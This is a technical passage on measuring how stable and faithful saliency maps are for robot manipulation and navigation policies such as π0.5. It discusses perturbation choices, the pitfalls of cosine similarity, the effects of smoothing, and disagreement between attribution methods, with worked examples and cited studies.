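| Max-sensitivity | Nothing | Maps that never change much within the radius |
| Relative input stability | The percentage change in the input | Maps whose scores change little in proportion to the input |
| Relative representation stability | The percentage change in the network's internal state | Maps that change only when the internal state does |
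| Relative output stability | The change in the logits | Maps that change only when the output does |

The relative measures can disagree sharply. If noise changes a robot's input by 1%, its internal state by 20% and the saliency map by 30%, the relative input score is 30, which suggests the map is very unstable, but the relative representation score is only 1.5. If the output hardly changes, the relative output score is very large because its denominator is close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues set a minimum denominator to prevent division by zero, but the score then depends on that minimum.

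Dividing by the change in internal state is the most sensible option when the policy may reach the same action in different ways. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that separates two classes of points arranged in circles. All the altered points kept their original class, but some had internal states that looked like those of the other class, so a faithful map could well differ for them. But a network's internal state can also change in ways that never affect its output, and dividing by those changes lowers the measured instability even when the map had no good reason to change.

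Percentage changes also give too much weight to unimportant patches. If the score of a patch of wall goes from 0.001 to 0.003, it rises by 200%, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.4 on the cup is only 20%. Dividing the norm of the change in the whole map by the norm of the map is safer.

All these measures use the worst case, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for with 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slower. At 5.18 seconds per map, 200 evaluations of ISS would take about 17 minutes per frame. The search may also find noise that no camera would produce. Random perturbations are more realistic, but the largest change found tends to grow with the number tried, so every method should be tested with the same number. Reporting the average change also helps.

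In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments, methods that perturb the input were generally less stable than methods based on gradients. LIME was especially unstable on handwritten digits because it gives each superpixel a single score, so a little noise can change many pixels' scores at once.

The names of these measures can be confusing. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, call an explanation stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more of the image becomes visible, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. In one example, a classifier recognises a loggerhead turtle from the patches LIME selected, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef". Sriram and Conati treat high "sensitivity" as good because they test how explanations respond to scrambled weights.

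### What to perturb for a robot

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed simulated manipulation tasks in seven ways and measured how often ten VLAs still succeeded. The table shows the percentage success rates of two of these models under the four changes most relevant to saliency maps.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Sensor noise | 79.4 | 76.7 |
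| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background texture | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 59.7 |

At these strengths, the changes are too disruptive for a stability test. A policy that fails because the camera has moved is probably doing something different, so its saliency map should change too. The evaluator should weaken each change until the actions for the original and changed images, computed with the same noise draws, differ by no more than the noise floor. The right strength will differ between policies and between types of change.

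Sensor noise is the simplest perturbation to apply, since nothing in the scene moves. Changing the lighting can move shadows as well as alter brightness, so if a policy uses a shadow to judge height, a change in what it relies on may be justified.

Changing the background texture is a fair test of an explanation's stability only if the policy ignores the background, which evaluators can't assume even when the background is irrelevant to the task. If a robot finds its cup by looking for a poster, changing the wall around the poster is a small perturbation, but changing the poster removes the evidence the policy uses to choose its action.

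A small camera shift moves every object in the image, so a faithful map has to move too. If a cup moves two patches to the left, two consistent maps may have no high-scoring patches in common. In simulation, the evaluator can calculate where each visible point has moved and align the maps before comparing them. Some patches will have no match because they have left the frame or gone behind something.

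**Adjacent frames** let an evaluator test stability without an artificial perturbation. For π0.5's simulated arm, recorded frames can be as little as 0.05 seconds apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's second version of the Lipschitz estimate suits this case because it compares an input only with nearby examples in a recorded dataset. The evaluator still has to align the saliency maps, especially for the wrist camera. The moments around a grasp are best scored separately, because the policy may start relying on something new from one frame to the next.

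A policy can compensate for a perturbed camera by using another. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's images with black frames and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero, so the wrist view was enough for many grasps. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) prevents this compensation by masking the wrist camera during both training and testing. Masking it only when evaluating a finished policy would give the policy unfamiliar inputs. It is better to keep all the cameras and compare their saliency maps together, to see whether saliency moves from one view to another.

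### When a changed map is a fault

The action and the map can each change or stay the same, which gives four cases:

| | Same map | Changed map |
|---|---|---|
| Same action | No sign of a fault, but a constant map would give the same result | Possible fault |
| Changed action | Possible without a fault, if the policy reads something new from the same place | Expected if the policy now relies on something else |

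When a perturbation changes the policy's action, a stability score can't show whether the saliency map is right, because a correct map may either stay the same or change. If a cup slides a centimetre within one image patch, the arm should go to a different place, but the map can rightly stay on the same patch. If dim light makes the policy fail to detect the cup and reach for the tap, the map should move to the tap. A deletion test can check whether the map is right in both cases.

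A perturbation suggests that the saliency method is unstable only if it changes the map but not the action. Even then, the map may be correct. The poster robot's map, for example, is faithful even though it jumps along the poster's edge. Similarly, a robot with two cameras could grasp the cup using the front view in bright light and the wrist view in dim light, so a correct map would change while the action stayed the same.

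To find out whether the robot has switched cameras, the evaluator can hide each region in both frames and measure the gain, which is how much the effect exceeds that of random masks. Suppose hiding the cup in the front view has a gain of 0.30 in bright light and 0.02 in dim light, while the gains for the wrist view are 0.03 and 0.28. These gains would show that the policy has switched, so a map that moves from the front view to the wrist view is correct. If the front view still has the larger gain in dim light, that move is an error. When both gains are near zero because either camera is enough, the evaluator can keep one view of the cup at a time and hide the other.

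A stability score should include only pairs of inputs for which the policy chooses the same action. The evaluator should report how many pairs this leaves, because a score based on 20% of the pairs covers much less of the policy's behaviour than one based on 90%. The evaluator should also check a sample of the largest map changes by hiding regions of the input, since some of these changes will correctly reflect a change in what the policy relies on.

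### Why unrelated maps can have a high cosine similarity

Many studies compare two maps with cosine similarity, which multiplies the scores patch by patch, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two maps:

cos(a, b) = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical maps score 1. People often assume that unrelated maps score about 0, but this is false when all the scores are positive.

Take two independent maps with n patches each, where the scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. Because the maps are independent, the average product of two matching scores is m², so the top of the formula is about nm². The average squared score is m² + s², so each map's length is about √(n(m² + s²)), and the product of the two lengths is n(m² + s²). Dividing and writing c for s/m gives:

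expected cosine ≈ m² / (m² + s²) = 1 / (1 + c²)

If saliency scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their coefficient of variation c (the standard deviation divided by the mean) satisfies c² = 1/3, and two maps of pure noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If the scores vary less, with c = 0.2, the similarity rises to 0.96. Maps with little variation therefore get high cosine similarities regardless of which regions they highlight. This is a reason for caution about the cosines above 0.95 that Zhang and colleagues report for all three methods they tried on π0.5.

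Cosine similarity can be misleading for the uncorrected ISS scores calculated earlier, which were 1 for the cell that matters and 0.7 for each of the other 48. If one map has its high score on the cup and another has it on the poster, their cosine similarity is 24.43 / 24.52 = 0.996, even though they highlight different objects as the one the policy uses.

Subtracting each map's average before computing the cosine solves this problem. The result is the Pearson correlation, which is about 0 for unrelated maps and −0.02 for the cup and poster maps. Rank correlation also has an expected value of 0 for unrelated maps, and a few extreme scores can't dominate it. But if most patches have almost no effect on the policy, their order is mostly noise, which lowers the rank correlation even when the maps agree on the important patches.

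Another option is to compare only the top 10% of patches in each map, dividing the number that appear in both by the number that appear in either. Two random sets share 1% of the image and together cover 19%, so the expected overlap is 0.01 / 0.19, or about 0.05. For π0.5's 768 patches, about 8 of the top 77 match by chance. The chance value rises with the size of the regions, reaching 0.33 if each map marks half the image.

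None of these corrections removes similarity caused by the layout of the scene, such as the fixed position of the gripper fingers in the wrist view. A more realistic floor is the average similarity between maps from different episodes, computed separately for each camera. If this floor is 0.50 and repeated maps of the same frame give a ceiling of 0.80, a similarity of 0.70 is two thirds of the way from floor to ceiling.

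### A navigation study in which similar maps were the problem

In their stage-aware navigation study, Yao and colleagues treat high similarity between maps from different stages as a defect. Their example is an agent told to walk past a pool table and then stop in front of a television. The pool table matters first and the television later, so the maps from the two stages should differ. They compared their maps with those of TAM, an existing method for explaining the words that vision-language models generate.

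TAM's maps from different stages had an average cosine similarity of 96.8%, compared with 57.4% for the new method. Yao and colleagues also compared how each method distributed its scores over the words of the instruction. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between stages, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.02 for TAM and 0.33 for the new method. A stability test that ignored the change of action would have rated TAM as more stable.

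The cosine floor complicates this result, because TAM's maps were also very flat. The top 10% of their scores held only 13.5% of the total, compared with 10% in a completely flat map. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, c is about 0.2, and even unrelated maps would have a cosine of 96%. The new method's top 10% held 43.4% of the total. If its scores follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values, the floor is only about 29%, well below the observed 57.4%.

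By this rough calculation, which is not in the study, TAM's maps may have been no more alike across stages than unrelated maps that are equally flat. It is impossible to tell from the 96.8% whether TAM kept marking things from the wrong stage or marked nearly everything at every stage. The divergence between word scores has the same weakness, since any two nearly even distributions are close together. Either way, the maps were of little use for telling the stages apart.

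Yao and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, on the navigation policy NaVILA. They hid the region each map marked and used the log-probability of the chosen action to compute the gain over random masks. The table shows this gain multiplied by 100.

| Method | R2R | RxR |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' method | 31.98 | 28.46 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.66 | 27.83 |
| TAM | 14.92 | 23.32 |
| DEX-AR | 14.54 | 21.13 |

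On R2R, the new method is clearly ahead. Hiding the region it marked cut the action's probability by about 27% more than random masks did. On RxR, it almost ties with Grad-CAM, and without error bars neither can be called better. TAM reached 82% of the new method's score on RxR, so the large difference in similarity between stages came with a much smaller difference in faithfulness.

The study's overall score makes the lead on RxR look larger, at 34.06 against 28.22 for Grad-CAM. That score combines faithfulness with how well the map matches objects related to the instruction, and nearly all of the lead comes from the second part. If a policy relied on an unrelated poster, a map that correctly marked the poster would get a worse overall score for doing so.

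The filter that removes isolated patches improved faithfulness on R2R from 26.61 to 30.82 when Yao and colleagues added it to the basic method, so it seems to have removed more noise than evidence on average.

### Stability depends on both the model and the method

A stability score describes a particular method applied to a particular model. Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue this in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper about medical image classifiers. They say that calling a model's explanations stable without naming the saliency method is like calling a result statistically significant without naming the test.

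Their experiment used three classifiers that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They made saliency maps of the same images before and after fine-tuning, using two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ gives the whole feature map one weight. To keep changes in accuracy from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 images that all three classifiers got right both times. They compared the regions scoring above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and correlated the full maps.

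| Classifier | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable LayerCAM maps, but DenseNet201 has the most stable Grad-CAM++ maps. Elangovan and Ting base their argument on this change in ranking. Their correlations suggest that the ranking also depends on the similarity measure, because ResNet50V2 ranks last by overlap but first by correlation for both methods. A threshold as low as 0.2 may mark a large part of the image, and large regions overlap a lot by chance.

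The experiment measures how maps change during training, but the same dependence holds for how they respond to a perturbed input. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant is at most G / (2σ), where G is the model's steepest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This limit doubles for a model with gradients twice as steep, unless the noise is doubled too.

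Elangovan and Ting reject the objection that an evaluator can simply choose the best method for the model and report its stability, on the grounds that there is no agreed way to make that choice. They accept a second objection, that saliency methods measure different things and so their stability should be expected to differ, but argue that this is why one method can't support a general claim about a model. Their argument seems right, but it also counts against their own suggestion that the changed maps reflect a reorganisation inside the classifiers, since the size of the change depends so much on the method.

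*DC-WAM* (2026) reports that its policy's attention stays on the moving parts of a scene as the images get worse, while a comparison policy's attention spreads to static distractors, and presents this as a sign that its policy is more robust. Steady attention may accompany a robust policy, but supporting that claim requires success rates on the same corrupted images and maps from a saliency method that accounts for the policy's action. An evaluator comparing two policies' stability should use at least two quite different saliency methods and report the score for each policy and method separately.

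## When faithfulness and stability conflict

The constant map, one of the earlier control maps, is perfectly stable but uninformative. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to their own max-sensitivity measure, which always gives such a map the best possible score. A useful map therefore has to change sometimes, and making it more stable can make it less faithful.

For some policies, faithfulness and stability do not conflict. Suppose a robot's sideways movement is always 0.8 times the cup's position plus 0.2 times the shelf's. The gradient is (0.8, 0.2) for every image, so the gradient map never changes, and it predicts the effect of moving either object exactly. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, note that an explanation cannot maximise faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity together unless the gradient is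 constant. Faithfulness and stability conflict when the gradient differs between two inputs, because a map that matches the gradient must differ too.

The gradient can change gradually, which is curvature, or suddenly, when the policy switches from one object to another. Only gradual change has a limited effect on the gradient map's stability and accuracy. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the map changes by at most Lr within a radius r, and its prediction of the effect of an input change of size d is wrong by at most Ld²/2. Yeh and colleagues derive bounds of this kind, which show that lower curvature helps both faithfulness and stability.

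### A policy that switches from the cup to the shelf

In this invented example, a robot picks up a cup and puts it on a shelf. Let s be the fraction of the task completed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The arm's motion depends only on the cup's position until the gripper touches the cup at s = 0.5, and only on the shelf's position after that. Written as (cup score, shelf score), the faithful map is (1, 0) before contact and (0, 1) afterwards. It jumps by √2 between two frames on either side of contact, however close together they are, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite.

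An evaluator could make the map more stable by blending the two halves over a window of width h centred on the switch. The shelf's score w rises linearly from 0 to 1 across the window, and the map is (1 − w, w). Each score changes at rate 1/h, so the Lipschitz constant is √(1/h² + 1/h²) = √2/h.

The blend is wrong everywhere inside the window. In the first half the correct map is (1, 0), so the squared error is w² + w² = 2w². Since ds = h dw, the first half contributes 2h ∫ w² dw from 0 to ½, which is h/12. The second half contributes the same, so the mean squared error is h/6.

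| Window width h | Lipschitz constant | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no blending) | Infinite | 0 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 0.033 |

The product of the last two columns is √2/6, or about 0.24, for any window that fits inside the task. Halving the sensitivity therefore doubles the error. A different blend wouldn't reduce the error without raising the sensitivity, because the centred straight line has the smallest mean squared error of any map with the same Lipschitz constant.

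The average also understates the error. At the moment of contact, the blended map gives the cup and the shelf 0.5 each, although the policy never uses both at once. In a 10-second task, a window of 0.2 lasts 2 seconds, or five of π0.5's decisions.

Evaluators can introduce this blending unintentionally. The ISS procedure makes maps at regular intervals and interpolates between them, so a switch between two maps becomes a gradual change. With maps 2 seconds apart in the same task, the expected error is h/3, or 0.067, which is double the figure in the table because the switch rarely falls in the middle of an interval.

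### When smoothing makes a map more faithful

The usual way to stabilise a map is to average it over nearby inputs, as SmoothGrad does with gradients. Averaging the faithful map of the cup-and-shelf policy over all moments within h/2 gives exactly the straight-line blend, so smoothing always reduces faithfulness for this policy. On image classifiers, however, Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing could improve both faithfulness and stability.

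They measured faithfulness with infidelity, which came up earlier for hidden patches. The general formula covers any change to the input:

INFD = average over I of (I · e(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is a change to the input, I · e(x) is the effect that the map e(x) predicts, and the bracket is the effect on the model's output f. The map with the lowest infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator includes. It is the plain gradient if the changes are vanishingly small and affect one input value at a time, and occlusion if each change resets one value to zero.

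A toy function from Yeh and colleagues shows how smoothing can help. Its output stays close to the average of two numbers, a and b, but at any point it responds to only one of them. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). Raising b to 12.1 barely changes the output but changes the gradient to (0, 1). Averaged over a wide area, the gradient is close to (0.5, 0.5).

If b rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the output rises by 2. The original gradient predicts no change, while the smoothed one correctly predicts a rise of 2. The smoothed map is therefore both more stable and more faithful for a change of this size. But if a rises by only 0.05, the output also rises by 0.05. The original gradient predicts this rise correctly, while the smoothed map predicts half of it.

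Yeh and colleagues prove that a smoothed map's max-sensitivity at a point is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original maps around it. Smoothing lowers the peaks in sensitivity but can raise it elsewhere. For example, at s = 0.42 in the cup-and-shelf task, the original map is constant, but a blend with h = 0.2 has already started to change.

The other theorem limits the smoothed map's infidelity:

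INFD(smoothed map) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD of the original maps nearby

C₁ and C₂ are ratios with the same denominator, the average squared error from using the maps of nearby inputs to predict the model's responses at x. The numerator of C₁ is the average squared difference between the model's responses at x and at those nearby inputs. The numerator of C₂ is the squared error of the averaged map, so C₂ is small when the individual maps' errors cancel out. If C₁ = 0.01 and C₂ = 0.4, the multiplier is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so smoothing at least halves the average infidelity. If C₁ = 0.16 and C₂ is unchanged, the multiplier is 2 and the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for C₁ up to 1/√2, but the multiplier is positive only when C₁ is below 0.25.

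Smoothing helps when the maps vary much more than the model's responses do. For the cup-and-shelf policy, the original map is always correct, so near the switch it varies exactly as much as the responses, which makes C₁ equal to 1, and the theorem does not apply.

Yeh and colleagues averaged their results over 50 images from each dataset. They measured infidelity by removing random squares from the image. The table shows their results for gradient times input. Lower values are better throughout.

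| Images | Max-sensitivity, plain | Max-sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.56 | 0.28 | 2.38 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Smoothing didn't make either score worse, but the digits were the only images on which it clearly improved both. The two standards also conflict in the ImageNet results. Yeh and colleagues built one map to minimise infidelity for the removed squares. It had by far the lowest infidelity of all the maps, 0.04, but also the highest max-sensitivity, 1.33. Sampling noise may explain part of that sensitivity, since they estimated the map from 20,000 random samples.

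Too much smoothing can make an explanation less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, max-sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity first fell and then gradually rose.

### When stability costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations without losing faithfulness. For other models, they prove that composing the model with a kernel, which averages the model's output over nearby inputs, gives strictly more robust explanations, but these may become less faithful as they become more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, argue that it can arise with any model, and support the theory with tests of six explanation methods on four network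 architectures.

Tan and Tian say they were the first to introduce the trade-off, but *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already reported in 2021 that increasing robustness reduced accuracy. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reported a related result about randomness in training rather than changes to the input. Smoothing made the maps less dependent on that randomness but also less faithful to the original gradient.

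These results are compatible with those of Yeh and colleagues because the measures of faithfulness differ. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's measure amounts to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and the distance is Euclidean. Gradient matching scores a map by ‖e(x) − ∇f(x)‖², its squared distance from the gradient. The plain gradient's distance is zero by definition, so smoothing can never improve its score. The plain gradient also does best on infidelity, the measure Yeh and colleagues use, when the perturbations are vanishingly small. With larger perturbations, the gradient may predict the change in the model's output poorly, and smoothing may then reduce the error.

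The evaluator therefore has to choose the image changes whose effects the map should predict before asking whether smoothing helps. For a robot, these changes are usually large, such as a cup moved 5 centimetres to the left or a poster removed from the wall. Measuring infidelity on such changes is more useful than checking whether the map matches the gradient, provided the altered images are realistic enough for the policy's response to be meaningful.

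Smoothing can also make a map less faithful without making it more stable. Tadesse and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on simple functions, including a sum of cubes, and measured the average difference between maps. More noise made the maps less faithful but no more alike. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation δ gives 3x² + 3δ². Every map shifts by the same amount, so adding noise increases the error but leaves the differences between maps unchanged.

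For an exponential function, more noise made both scores worse. Averaging eˣ over the same noise multiplies it by e^(δ²/2), so at δ = 1 every score and every difference between maps grows by 65%. Rescaling all the maps to the same length would remove this effect.

Tadesse and colleagues propose choosing the scores directly, by minimising a weighted sum of the map's error and its differences from other maps. Users can set the balance by choosing the weights. For two frames on either side of the switch from cup to shelf, with equal weight on the squared errors and the squared difference between the maps, the best maps are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). These differ by a third as much as the faithful maps do. The method makes the compromise explicit, but both maps still show the policy using an object it ignores.

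Some people may prefer a compromise between faithfulness and stability. Tadesse and colleagues cite a user study in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but reasoned better about hypothetical cases with robust ones.

### Why a map is unstable

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. This is reasonable when the instability comes from the saliency method, but not when the policy is changing, so it is important to find the cause before smoothing.

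Sampling noise is the easiest cause to identify and fix. The evaluator measures how much repeated maps of one frame differ, then repeats the measurement with four times as many masks. If noise is responsible, the typical difference halves. More masks improve faithfulness and stability together, because a score with sampling variance v/N from N masks has an expected squared error of v/N, and two runs have an expected squared difference of 2v/N. For ISS on π0.5, 400 masks would take about 21 seconds per map and 1,600 about 83 seconds. Averaging the maps of neighbouring frames also reduces noise, but it can blur a real switch, so the extra masks should go to the same frame.

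If repeated maps of the same frame agree but maps of neighbouring frames differ greatly, the policy itself may be erratic. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a model's sensitivity from that of its explanation, and notes that a faithful explanation of a fast-changing model may have to change fast too. The evaluator can check whether the policy is changing, or only the map, with the same hiding test as for a switch between cameras. If the effects of hiding each region also jump between frames, the policy is erratic and a faithful map should show it. The robot that uses whichever stretch of the poster's edge is sharpest would give this result.

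If the effects of hiding a region barely change between nearby inputs but the map's predictions change a lot, the map is inaccurate for at least one of those inputs. Yeh and colleagues also prove a minimum for this error. Suppose the map's predicted effect differs by A between two nearby inputs, while the policy's output differs by at most B between them, whether or not the region is hidden. If A is larger than 2B, the infidelity for at least one of the inputs is at least ((A − 2B) / 2)². With A = 1 and B = 0.1, this minimum is 0.16.

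Stabilising the map of an erratic policy changes what the map describes. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, a procedure for stabilising maps, which slightly lowered the standard faithfulness scores of some methods but significantly raised scores that took noise into account. The paper suggests that the unstabilised maps were overfitting to artefacts or fragile features. But if the policy uses a fragile feature, a map that marks it is correct.

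When a policy really switches evidence, the measured effects also change, but at a consistent point in the task. The evaluator can measure the effects of hiding the cup and the shelf throughout several rollouts, then line up the recordings by the moment the gripper closes. If hiding the shelf starts to have a larger effect than hiding the cup within a decision or two of that moment in 18 of 20 rollouts, the policy has switched. The policy is erratic if the object with the larger effect keeps changing at unpredictable times.

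Smoothing across a real switch hides the most informative part of the recording. It is better to split the recording at the switch and score stability separately in each part. In the cup-and-shelf task, the faithful map is constant within each part, so faithfulness and stability no longer conflict. The evaluator should locate the split from the gripper signal or the measured effects, never from the map, or any faulty jump in the map could be mistaken for a real switch.

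### Smoothing the map or training a smoother policy

A SmoothGrad map is also the exact gradient of a different policy, one that runs on many noisy copies of each image and averages the outputs. This is because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average output. If a team deploys that averaged policy, the smoothed map is the right one to use. Jin and colleagues similarly note that mathematical guarantees of stability apply to the smoothed classifier and not to the original. They found that mild smoothing, which randomly hides some of the input, made predictions more stable with little loss of accuracy, while the heavy smoothing that earlier guarantees needed reduced accuracy more.

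Averaging is riskier for a robot because the average of two routes around an obstacle can run straight into it, as in the earlier example. Averaging is also slow. At the rate measured for ISS, 50 copies would take about 2.6 seconds, while π0.5's simulated arm needs a new decision every 0.4 seconds.

The alternative is to train a policy that responds more smoothly. Yeh and colleagues tried this by training on adversarial images. On handwritten digits, the max-sensitivity of gradient times input fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Both measures improved for all eight kinds of map they tested. However, infidelity is in squared units of the model's output, so a network whose outputs change half as much will have a quarter of the infidelity even if its maps are no better. A fair comparison would divide infidelity by the average squared change in output.

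Their theoretical argument is weaker than their experiment. They show that the adversarial training loss is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties for steep gradients and high curvature. Reducing a loss doesn't necessarily reduce its upper bound, so this result can't prove that adversarial training lowers curvature.

Results in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) also suggest that the benefit is not general. On Adult, a table of census data, an attack on the explanations left 87.6% of the gradient's top eight features in place for an ordinary model but only 68.4% for an adversarially trained one. One version of the paper's training method raised the figure to 97.5% but lowered it from 71.8% to 57.3% for Integrated Gradients, so training that stabilises one kind of map can destabilise another.

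A more robust model does not always have more faithful saliency maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one form of training made image models more robust to changes in a planted shortcut and increased their preference for the foreground, but lowered the fidelity of their explanations.

Even when training improves both faithfulness and stability, it produces a new policy, as fine-tuning on masked inputs does, and the new saliency map explains that policy, not the original one. A team that deploys the new policy has to repeat the tests of task success and faithfulness.

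To explain a policy already in use, an evaluator can smooth only the saliency map. Subhash and colleagues recommend maximising robustness subject to a faithfulness constraint. In practice, this means setting a minimum faithfulness score, which would rule out a constant map, and then choosing the most stable of the remaining maps.

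## Why agreement between saliency maps does not establish a cause

Faithfulness tests take many runs of the policy, so people often look for agreement instead. They trust a saliency map more if a second method produces a similar one, if the high scores fall on the object a person would have marked, or if the map fits a sensible account of what the policy is doing. All three can occur when the map is wrong about what caused the action.

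### Agreement between methods

Many saliency methods share most of their formula, so they may mark the same region for that reason alone. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence that the policy depends on that region.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables of data, news text and photographs.

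On the tabular data, the methods that agreed had similar formulas. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which is an average of gradients. Gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which also multiplies a gradient by the input. The methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. For a linear model and a baseline of zero, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are the same formula, so they necessarily agree.

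On the photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods hide combinations of regions and fit a linear model to the results, and Krishna and colleagues gave them the same regions to hide. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel on the same classifier, had a rank correlation of 0.001. An engineer's confidence in the map would therefore depend on which pair they happened to compare.

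Some agreement is also due to chance. One of the tables had only seven features, and the comparison used each method's top five. Two sets of five features picked at random from seven share 71% of their members on average, by a calculation that is not in the study.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. If two methods agree on a model trained this way, their agreement is no longer independent support for either.

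When methods disagree, people often choose between them for poor reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or was more recent (33%) and that one explanation matched intuition better (32%), which amounts to choosing the more plausible map. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

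### When every method misses the cup

Suppose a robot sees a cup through its front camera and its wrist camera, and moves towards it at speed a = max(u, v), where u and v are the strengths of the cup's signal in the front and wrist views. Both are 1 when the cup is visible.

| Hidden | u | v | Speed | Fall in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Cup in the front view | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
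| Cup in the wrist view | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup in both views | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any method that hides one region at a time gives both views of the cup a score of zero, whether it uses black squares, grey squares or blur, and whether it measures the squared distance or the drop in probability. Ten such methods would agree perfectly, and an engineer would wrongly conclude that the robot ignores the cup, although it stops moving when the cup disappears from both views. Each zero correctly describes what happens when the robot loses one view, but the two zeros together do not show whether the robot uses the cup.

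Different kinds of methods can produce the same error. If the wrist signal is slightly weaker, with u = 1 and v = 0.8, the gradient is 1 for the front view and 0 for the wrist view. Hiding the front view lowers the speed by 0.2, and hiding the wrist view changes nothing. Gradients and occlusion both assign the wrist view zero importance, but if the front camera fails, the wrist view alone keeps the robot moving at 80% of its speed.

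Hiding several regions at once helps, as it did for ISS in the earlier two-camera example, but one score per region still can't show that the two views are redundant. Shapley values give each view of the cup 0.5. They would also give each view 0.5 if the speed were the average of u and v, so that losing either camera halved it. A robot that can lose either camera without slowing down therefore gets the same map as one that can't. To tell them apart, the evaluator can subtract the effects of hiding each view alone from the effect of hiding both. The result is 1 for the first robot and 0 for the second.

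Testing every pair of π0.5's 768 patches would take 294,528 runs, or about six and a half hours per decision at 0.079 seconds a run. Testing whole objects takes far fewer runs. With six objects and three cameras, hiding each object in all views at once takes six runs, and hiding it in each view separately takes 18 more. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives theoretical support for testing patches in groups. It proves that scoring features one at a time fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and that scoring groups of features can succeed.

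*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit. No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when some features are collinear, meaning that one largely determines another, as with two views of the same cup. Stable here means that the ranking stays the same across equally good models, rather than across perturbed inputs.

Suppose two training runs produce equally successful policies, but one relies more on the front view and the other more on the wrist view. A faithful saliency method must rank a different view first for each policy, while a method that is stable across training runs must rank the same view first for both. A method can avoid this contradiction by ranking the views as tied, but then its ranking is incomplete. In this case, an engineer who retrains the policy and sees the same view ranked first again may be reassured,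 even though one of the two rankings is wrong.

### Scores that agree by definition

Integrated Gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they satisfy two mathematical rules. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for the baseline. If the output is a sum of functions that each take one feature, linearity requires each feature's score to depend only on that feature's function.

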